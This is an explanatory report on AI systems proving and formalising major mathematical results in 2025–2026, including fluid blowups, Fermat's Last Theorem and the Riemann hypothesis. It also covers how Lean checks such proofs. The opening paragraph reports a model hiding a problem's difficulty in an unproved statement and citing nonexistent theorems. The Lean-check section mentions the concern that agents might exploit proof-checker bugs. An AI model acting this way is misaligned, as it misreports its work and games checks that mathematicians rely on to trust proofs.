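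General models still benefit from Lean's strict proof checking. In failed attempts, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved statement. It also cited nonexistent theorems as established results. Lean exposed both faults. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit Lean's feedback with much of the basic version's success, and they expect the full system's remaining advantage on hard problems to shrink as general models improve. Lean may therefore remain useful for longer than AlphaProof's specially trained search.

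## Singularities in the equations of fluid flow

Mathematicians have used both routes to study whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. In 2025, Google DeepMind and several universities built neural networks to search for breakdowns in simplified equations. In 2026, general-purpose models proved that breakdowns occur, including in the equations of a million-dollar prize problem. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked on both the neural networks and some of the later proofs. These projects offer the closest case to a direct comparison of the two routes, although the 2025 project had a different intermediate goal.

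### The equations and the prize problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. For an incompressible fluid of constant density, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each point and time, and the left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of pressure *p*, viscosity *ν* (the friction that evens out differences in velocity) and an outside force *f*, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The condition ∇ · *u* = 0 means that a parcel can't shrink in one direction without stretching in another. The Euler equations are the same except that *ν* is zero, so they describe a fluid without friction.

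A singularity, or blowup, occurs when a flow starts smoothly but its speed, or how steeply its speed changes, grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations stop describing the fluid at a blowup. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that this has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules, whereas the equations treat fluids as continuous.

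In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The official statement, by Charles Fefferman, lists four alternatives. In A and B, every smooth flow stays smooth forever when no outside force acts. In C and D, some smooth flow breaks down under a smooth outside force. A and C concern infinite space, while B and D concern a space that repeats periodically. The force and all its rates of change must stay finite, which rules out a blowup caused by an infinitely strong force.

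A blowup is easier to construct with an outside force, because mathematicians can adjust the force as well as the flow. A wall can also help, but then the fluid's contact with the wall may cause the blowup. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that without a wall, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff".

### Neural networks that learn a single solution

An ordinary simulation has trouble following a blowup to the end because the quantities in it grow too fast. Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, looked instead for self-similar blowups, which keep the same shape as they shrink. The shape stays fixed in coordinates that shrink at the same rate.

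Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model, shows how this works. Each parcel of fluid keeps its velocity, so fast parcels catch up with slow ones. Suppose the blowup happens at time 1, and write the velocity as

*u*(*x*, *t*) = (1 − *t*)^λ × *U*(*y*), where *y* = *x* / (1 − *t*)^(1+λ)

Time then drops out of the equation, which leaves a condition on the fixed profile *U*:

−λ*U* + ((1 + λ)*y* + *U*)*U*′ = 0

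For λ = ½, one solution is the smooth curve *y* = −*U* − *U*³, whose slope at the origin is −1. In the original coordinates, the slope there is −1/(1 − *t*), which reaches −10 at *t* = 0.9 and −100 at *t* = 0.99, and becomes infinite at *t* = 1. In many equations of this kind, smooth profiles seem to exist only for isolated values of λ, so the search has to find λ and the profile together.

Wang and colleagues represented each profile with a physics-informed neural network, which takes a position and returns the solution's value there. Training needs no measurements. The training program substitutes the network's output into the equation at many points, computes the residual, which is the amount by which the two sides differ, and adjusts the network to reduce it. Each network learns only one solution, unlike AlphaFold, which learned from many proteins to predict new ones.

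The team built a lot of mathematics into the networks. They transformed the inputs to give the output the right symmetry. For example, a network that receives only *y*² must give the same value at *y* and −*y*. They also used a change of coordinates to map infinite space to a finite region, and a multiplying factor to make the solution fade at the correct rate far away. Early runs suggested that certain solutions fell to zero near the origin faster than symmetry required, so the team built that behaviour into later networks, and training became more stable.

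The researchers also needed far more precision than usual. Standard training methods mostly follow the slope of the error. The team used a Gauss–Newton optimiser, which chooses better steps by also using a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters. A network with 10,000 parameters needs a matrix of 100 million entries, which is manageable, but the method would be impractical for a language model with billions of parameters. In one test, the optimiser reduced the largest residual to about 10⁻⁸ in three hours on a single graphics processor. For some solutions, the team then trained a second network to correct the small error left by the first.

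The smallest residuals, about 10⁻¹³, were for a one-dimensional model of the Euler equations and were close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. Residuals were between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁸ for flow through porous material such as soil, and between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ for the Boussinesq equations, which model atmospheric flows. When a wall bounds the fluid, the Boussinesq equations behave almost exactly like the Euler equations for a flow that is symmetric around an axis.

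Most of the new singularities were unstable, so the slightest change to the starting flow would prevent them. Mathematicians suspected that, without a wall, any singularity in the Euler or Navier–Stokes equations would also be unstable. They also expected a highly unstable blowup to be fast enough for viscosity to matter little, which might help extend results from Euler to Navier–Stokes. Wang and colleagues found three unstable solutions each for the porous-media and Boussinesq equations. The values of λ followed a simple pattern, approximately 1 + 1/(1.4187*n* + 1.0863) for the *n*th unstable Boussinesq solution, which provides a good starting guess for later searches.

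### From a small residual to a proof

A small residual doesn't prove that an exact solution exists nearby. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that one does using interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. It might store one-third as "between 0.3333 and 0.3334" and carry such ranges through the calculation. If the final ranges are narrow enough, a theorem can guarantee an exact solution close to the approximate one. Buckmaster described this approach in a July 2026 talk, whose abstract theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted. Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou had already used it to prove blowup for the Euler equations in a cylinder with a wall.

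Wang and colleagues considered their best one-dimensional solutions precise enough for a proof of this kind. They had no solution for the Euler or Navier–Stokes equations without a wall, and they named the Euler case as a key remaining challenge. Steep parts of a solution had also dominated the training error and hidden the faint signal needed to find λ. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, a follow-up by Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025), fixed this by dividing the residual by the local steepness. This brought the rest of the one-dimensional solutions to a precision of about 10⁻¹³ and the porous-media ones to between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹³.

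In February 2026, a theoretical result cast doubt on the planned next step. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* reports that three mathematicians showed that practically any Euler blowup with symmetry around an axis would disappear once friction was added back. One of them, Vlad Vicol, thought the neural-network programme might still find an Euler blowup without a wall, but he expected a Navier–Stokes blowup to need "some kind of interplay" between viscosity and flow.

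In September 2026, a separate team reported a candidate singularity in the Euler equations without a wall or an outside force, again using a physics-informed network. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called it promising but noted that a rigorous proof of its stability was still missing and might take enormous effort.

### Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method

Most of the field relied on simulations, but Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa used techniques that involved no computers, which Martínez-Zoroa had introduced in his 2021 doctoral thesis.

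The method takes advantage of the outside force *f*. Any incompressible flow *u* solves the Navier–Stokes equations exactly if *f* is defined as whatever is left over when *u* is put into them. So it is easy to write down a flow that blows up under some force, but hard to keep that force smooth as the flow becomes infinite.

*Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) explains how to construct, in stages, a flow that blows up under a smooth force. The construction begins with a smooth flow and adds a small ripple with a much shorter wavelength. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple hardly affects the larger flow. Just before the blowup, the ripple becomes strong enough to amplify a still finer ripple. Repeating this without end, at ever shorter intervals, gives a flow that blows up in finite time. Because each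 ripple nearly satisfies the equations by itself, it adds very little to the force.

For the force to be smooth, fine ripples must add extremely little to it, because each derivative (rate of change) magnifies them. Suppose the *j*th ripple has frequency 2*ʲ* and adds an amount of size 2⁻³*ʲ* to the force. Each derivative multiplies that amount by about 2*ʲ*. The contributions to the first and second derivatives still shrink from one ripple to the next, but those to the third stay the same size and those to the fourth grow, so the total force is not smooth. If the amount instead falls as 2 to the power −*j*², the contributions to every derivative eventually shrink, and the force is smooth.

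By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a blowup for the Euler equations with a rough force. They later constructed one for the simpler porous-media equation in which every spatial derivative of the force stayed bounded. But they had not found a smooth force that produces a blowup for Euler or Navier–Stokes.

### A year with general models

Buckmaster took up their method about a year before the breakthrough, with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. They worked with general language models from several companies, including OpenAI. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. A week later they had a Lean-checked version.

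Alpöge and Buckmaster released that result on 7 September, along with proofs for the Boussinesq and porous-media equations. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu wrote the porous-media paper, in which the force is smooth in time as well as in space. Tao judged that the new variant of the method would probably extend to Navier–Stokes.

The models did much of the mathematics, but experts chose the approach, worked on it for months, and had to make the proofs readable. Buckmaster called the first model-written proof Alpöge sent him the most "horrendous" he had ever read and described one of the released papers as "AI slop".

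### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth force, establishing alternatives C and D of the prize problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an internal general model found the blowup. On 1 September, staff had set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and some easier questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that solutions always stay smooth, and others that they can break down.

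About 100 agents first took roughly 50 hours to find an Euler blowup with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Staff also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to pass the most useful ideas from each group to the others. The successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, put the computing cost at several million dollars.

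The 165-page proof, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs a vortex in a fluid that starts at rest. Fluid spirals inwards and leaves along the axis, so the core spins faster as it narrows. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the core's radius shrinks like τ^½, its height like τ^(½−*h*), and its speed grows like τ^(−½−*h*), where *h* is a fixed number below 1/100. When τ falls by a factor of 100, the radius falls tenfold and the speed rises slightly more than tenfold. The core's volume falls nearly a thousandfold, while the square of its speed rises a little more than a hundredfold. Its kinetic energy therefore falls, which is how the speed can become infinite while the total energy stays finite.

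The vortex alone would need an infinite force in the ring-shaped region around its core, so the proof adds rapid pulses there. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, which the vortex's shear amplifies until viscosity damps it out. The pulses carry momentum in a way that cancels the infinite part of the force, and further corrections leave the remaining force smooth. Viscosity remains important in the core throughout, much as Vicol had expected.

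### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster released his results with a statement about his dealings with OpenAI. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, he alleged that OpenAI had turned to the forcing approach after hearing about the pair's work. He also said that on a call that weekend OpenAI had offered him sole authorship of a Navier–Stokes paper crediting its model, and that Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge, who works for a competitor. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Codex throughout their project. Buckmaster said Bubeck told him that the model had no access to their prompts but would not say whether it had been trained on user data.

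OpenAI says it began its work after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and realised only later that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster. It says it offered them a joint announcement after finishing its own proof. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, and it recognises their priority on the forced Euler equations. But it says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

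In both accounts, a rumour prompted OpenAI's effort, but neither establishes whether the pair's drafts contributed to the model's training. Comparing the proofs doesn't resolve the question either. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, while Bubeck said its Euler proof used totally different means. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the basic method, so agents could have learned it without any private drafts. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that the dispute raises the question of whether other researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

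The influence of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is much clearer. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Yet the mathematician Emily Riehl (2026) found that OpenAI's original Navier–Stokes paper cited neither of them, and that the company replaced it with a longer version on the day of the announcement. The introduction to OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* does discuss their results.

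### Blowup without an outside force

OpenAI's proof settled the prize problem as Fefferman had written it, but the proof uses an outside force, and most experts think of the problem without one. Scientific American noted that some could therefore see the proof as a loophole. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

The objection became much weaker in November. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster, again relying heavily on AI, had produced a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force and a Lean version of the proof. With Coiculescu, they had also written a readable proof for the unforced Euler equations.

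| Date | Who | Equations | Outside force | Wall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepMind and university mathematicians | Porous media and Boussinesq | None | Yes | Precise numerical solutions, not proofs |
| August 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Euler | Smooth | No | Proof |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's agents | Euler | None | No | Proof |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's agents | Navier–Stokes | Smooth | No | Proof |
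| November 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | None | No | Proof |

The November proof started from an approximate numerical solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then used rigorous estimates to show that an exact solution lies nearby. This approach is different from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method and close to the strategy behind the 2025 neural networks. Tao describes it as one of the expected paths to the result, but doesn't say whether a neural network produced the numerical solution.

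### How direct the contest was

General models reached the famous results first by a wide margin. But the 2025 team never attempted the forced problem. Its networks were designed to find precise solutions of simpler equations, and they did so with modest resources. OpenAI had far more computing power and another year of AI progress to draw on. It also tried all the open Millennium problems and announced a solution to only one.

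The general models' clearest advantage was that they could change approach. A language model can take the idea of an endless series of finer and finer ripples from published papers, test variants of it and write the proof, while a network built to represent one fixed profile can't switch to that idea. The idea came from two people working outside the neural-network programme, so the September proofs are stronger evidence that general models can extend human theory very quickly than that they could have succeeded without it.

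The results also don't show that the neural-network programme had chosen a bad strategy. The February objection applied to Euler blowups with symmetry around an axis, and the November proof succeeded with a related numerical approach. Buckmaster's years of experience with such methods probably helped him direct the models, though it's hard to say how much.

### What mathematicians learned

In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR that two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians were complaining that its solution told them little. Tao had made a related point on the day the first results came out. He regards solving such problems as "only a proxy goal" for understanding, and thinks even the Navier–Stokes problem matters far less without that understanding.

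The complaint seems fair for September, but it may not stay fair. OpenAI's paper includes a physical account of its vortex and pulses, and by November the unforced Euler result had a readable proof. The unforced Navier–Stokes paper still needed work, though Tao found its general strategy clear. Specialised tools don't guarantee understanding either. The 2025 networks produced a formula for λ that fits the numbers, but Wang and colleagues had no derivation of it.

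Having an author to talk to also helps. Tao learned the main ideas of the forced Euler proof in a half-hour phone call with Buckmaster, who had spent weeks working through what the models had written.

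## Machine-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2026, AI systems translated the human proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. In November, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the best-known open problem in mathematics, and released the proof only as Lean code.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

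Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months later a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles spent a year repairing, partly with Richard Taylor.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = *c*ᵖ for some positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and some prime *p* of at least 5 (earlier mathematicians had settled exponents 3 and 4). These numbers define a curve, *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ). Wiles showed that curves of this type are modular, meaning that a highly symmetric function called a modular form encodes how many solutions the curve's equation has in arithmetic modulo almost every prime. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then implies that a particularly simple modular form exists. There is no such form, so the original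 equation has no solution.

A Lean proof has to include the obvious steps that a written proof skips. It also has to prove the earlier theorems that a written proof only cites, unless Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library, already contains them. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems by more than 700 contributors, according to the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, but most of the theory behind Wiles's proof was missing. Hales also reports that, before AI, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years.

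In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Its contributors work from a blueprint, a document that splits the proof into small statements. The blueprint for the first phase alone is 86 pages long. They expected the work to take years.

Anthropic finished first, with dozens of Claude agents working on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from 7 to 17 August 2026. They wrote about 13 million lines of Lean and used about six billion output tokens from an unreleased general-purpose model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's agents used more than twenty times as many tokens on the Navier–Stokes equations, but they had to find a new proof, while Claude could follow Wiles's.

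Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics for the run and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who set out to test Claude on the problem, occasionally suggested what to do next.

### How the agents divided the work

Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics designed by Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University.

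Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. Each statement is a "card" that an agent can choose to work on. An agent can use another card's statement before anyone has proved it, so many agents can work in parallel. The platform stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation. It also describes each statement in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse one another's results.

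Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. They also corrected one another's plans. One agent's approach assumed that the coefficients of certain functions had bounded denominators. On the third day, another agent pointed out that this was wrong, and the first agent confirmed the error with an example and abandoned the approach. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma marked as a few days' work depended on Ribet's theorem, which the shared plan listed as months of work.

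The agents often overestimated how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three more weeks for a theorem by Barry Mazur that the proof needs, but they finished it that evening.

The agents also relied on a lot of human work. They followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's proof, and took the opening steps from the Imperial blueprint. They adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and from an earlier formalisation of a special case, and built everything else on Mathlib.

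A general-purpose model did in 11 days what experts had expected to take years, which favours the general route. But it needed a platform built for formalisation, as well as the experts' library and plans. Experts check what goes into Mathlib so that others can rely on it. Claude's code is more than five times the size of Mathlib, and Anthropic says it isn't yet in a form that would be accepted into Mathlib. Buzzard was nevertheless impressed, and thinks AI-written formal proofs are now robust enough for others to build on.

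### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups consists of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The proof that this list is complete fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

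Axiom Math, a company devoted to mathematics, formalised the whole proof in October 2026. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed many mistakes in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy.

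The most serious problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. One example of an unbalanced group consists of all the rearrangements of seven cards that an even number of swaps can produce. One of them, *t*, swaps card 1 with card 2 and card 3 with card 4. The rearrangements that give the same result whether they come before or after *t* form a smaller group, the centralizer of *t*. Inside it, cycling cards 5, 6 and 7 gives a normal subgroup (the kind that lets mathematicians break a group down) with three elements. The full group is simple, so its only normal subgroup of odd size is the one containing just the rearrangement that leaves every card in place. Mathematicians call a group unbalanced when a centralizer like this has an odd-sized normal subgroup that doesn't lie inside an odd-sized normal subgroup of the full group.

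The theorem describes what unbalanced groups can look like. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its 1986 proof depended on a false assertion. Huxiu gives the group PSL₂(49) as a counterexample to the assertion and reports that Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a new argument based on Solomon's work from 1976. The whole classification depends on this theorem, yet the flaw had apparently gone unnoticed for forty years. This is the best evidence so far that formalisation can do more than confirm what mathematicians already know.

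Axiom's run and Anthropic's differed in too many ways to be a fair test of a specialist company against a general model. Axiom's agents had a much longer proof to translate. They also had more human direction: Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, list 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematical work, and the agents received a blueprint at the start. The number of lines isn't a good measure of achievement either. Hales reports that one AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions shrank from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000 when its makers removed unnecessary code.

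### The August result on zeta zeros

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, which is first defined by the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers *s*, which have a real part and an imaginary part (a multiple of the square root of −1). The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to *x* never differs from its expected value by much more than √*x*.

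Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. His later messages were mostly encouragement.

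Claude combined two recent lines of research with a paper by Enrico Bombieri from 2000. Its innovation was to treat both kinds of zero in one algebraic expression, where zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. An inequality based on totals and squares then gives a minimum number of positive directions. The simplest inequality of this kind is that if a list of numbers has a positive sum *S* and their squares add up to *Q*, at least *S*²/*Q* of the numbers are positive. For 100 numbers with a sum of 60 and squares adding up to 90, at least 40 must be positive, even if nobody knows which ones.

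Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explains that even reaching 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because the percentage describes a long-run proportion. For example, only 0.1% of the numbers up to a million are squares, and the share keeps falling towards zero. In this sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, even though there are infinitely many squares. Similarly, a single zero off the line would disprove the Riemann hypothesis without changing the percentage.

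Three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic said it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to one. James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the full problem, even on a very optimistic view.

Anthropic and Maynard may still have been right about the techniques. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Terence Tao's first impression that the November proof draws on much of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large web of links between number theory and other fields. These methods are very different from an inequality about positive and negative directions. But as a forecast for the problem, the August remarks would have been badly wrong, because an AI system could succeed by another method.

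### The November proof

Levent Alpöge, who had already used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, announced the proof on 20 November in a four-page note. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no accompanying paper. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

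Alpöge is a number theorist, and he contributed much more than Sumner had in August. Quanta Magazine's account, which Torres summarises, describes how Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, and contrasts this with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Lean code doesn't record which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude, so the proof is strong evidence of what a general model can do with an expert, but weaker evidence of what it could do without one.

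### What a Lean check establishes

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code: whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean.

Even compiling a proof can be difficult. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof Anthropic had sent him, his computer ran out of memory, so he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, since unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files.

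Only the kernel, the small program at Lean's core, can approve a proof. A mistake by an AI model or in any other part of Lean therefore can't make a false proof pass, but a mistake in the kernel could. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in the kernel and other proof checkers, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

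The usual safeguard is to export the proof and run several independently written checkers on it, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and wrote con-leche, a checker that has been formally proved, relative to standard set theory, never to accept a false proof.

The kernel confirms only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so the assumptions need checking too. A programmer could declare the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would not object. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and this list would expose the trick. It would also expose any use of "sorry", a placeholder that lets an author leave a gap. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms:

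- Two statements that each imply the other count as equal.
- If a collection is not empty, one can choose an element from it.
- If a relation treats two objects as equivalent, they become equal in the new collection formed by grouping equivalent objects together.

The Riemann proof passed all these checks. Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the announcement. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, which several checkers, including con-leche, accepted. The checkers ran on the exported file, which can't carry out instructions hidden in the original code. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. It found only the three standard axioms,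 and an independent kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depend on.

Another risk is that someone changes the meaning of a term deep inside the code, and a program called a comparator checks for this. The checkers put the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a file that uses only Mathlib, and two comparators confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Experts had written the statement well before the proof existed, as part of work that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes.

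### A true statement that nobody meant

A comparator can show that two formal statements match, but people have to judge whether either means what they intended. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether an odd perfect number exists, a very old question. A number is perfect if its divisors, leaving out the number itself, add up to it. For example, 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Suppose the formal definition forgets to leave out the number itself:

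*n* is perfect if the sum of all its divisors equals *n*.

Suppose a Lean definition mistakenly calls a number perfect when it equals the sum of all its divisors, including itself. The only divisor of 1 is 1, so 1 counts as an odd perfect number. Lean will correctly accept a one-line proof that an odd perfect number exists, with no extra axioms and no bug in the kernel. The theorem is true under this definition, but it doesn't address the old question about odd perfect numbers. Testing the definition on 6, which is perfect, would reveal the mistake, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12.

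Mistakes that make a statement false are easier to notice. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so any attempt to prove it in Lean will fail.

Library conventions can cause similar trouble. *The Herzog–Schönheim Conjecture for Solvable Groups* (2026) concerns dividing a group into several non-overlapping pieces, each a shifted copy of a subgroup. A subgroup's index is the number of its shifted copies needed to fill the group. For example, the whole numbers split into the even numbers (index 2), the numbers 1, 5, 9 and so on (index 4), and the numbers 3, 7, 11 and so on (index 4). The conjecture is that two of the indices are always equal. In Mathlib, a subgroup of infinite index has index 0, so two such subgroups would trivially count as having equal indices. This does not affect the result, because the paper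 proves that every index in such a division is finite. The accompanying code puts the theorem's statement in a separate file so that readers can inspect it without reading the proof.

The amount of reading needed to check a statement varies enormously and has little to do with the length of the proof.

| Theorem | Lean code | Duration | Definitions behind the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | 11 days | Whole numbers and powers |
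| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | 24 days | About 5,600 lines, in an AI-generated library |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines, later 76,000 | Months | The zeta function, in Mathlib |

Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups in the statement that Axiom proved. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. If a definition had left out a real simple group, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false, so Axiom could not have proved it. But the proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad. At the extreme, a definition that let in every group would make the theorem true but worthless. There is no sign of such a mistake, but ruling it out requires reading the definitions.

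A Lean proof may also differ from the paper published with it. Buzzard found that, of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not correspond to the written one. In such cases Lean confirms the formal theorem, but the written argument could still contain errors.

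### Correctness, readability and understanding

By 21 November, mathematicians could be confident that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but hardly anyone could say why. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford had also posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. People could read this proof, but about eight hours later Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems, which left its correctness in doubt.

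On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a Lean version of Alpöge's proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it. Sernau's group also released a "readable" edition, about four times as long as the compact one, with extra explanation that a person may need.

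Rubinstein has begun writing an account in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. His 265-page draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen statements, none of which the draft proves outright. A reader can follow the outline of the argument but still has to rely on Lean for the hardest parts.

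In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He would say he knows a result only after studying the proof and convincing himself. Mathematicians have always accepted many theorems on trust, but usually the author or a few specialists understood the proof. When an AI writes the proof, it may be that no one understands it at first.

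Faster formalisation won't solve this by itself. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that a rush to formalise everything could do "lasting damage". Shared definitions are one likely source of trouble, since a mistake in one affects every later theorem that uses it. Anthropic expects formal proofs to accompany most new results, but says they should not replace explanations that people can understand.

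## Language models trained for one science compared with general ones

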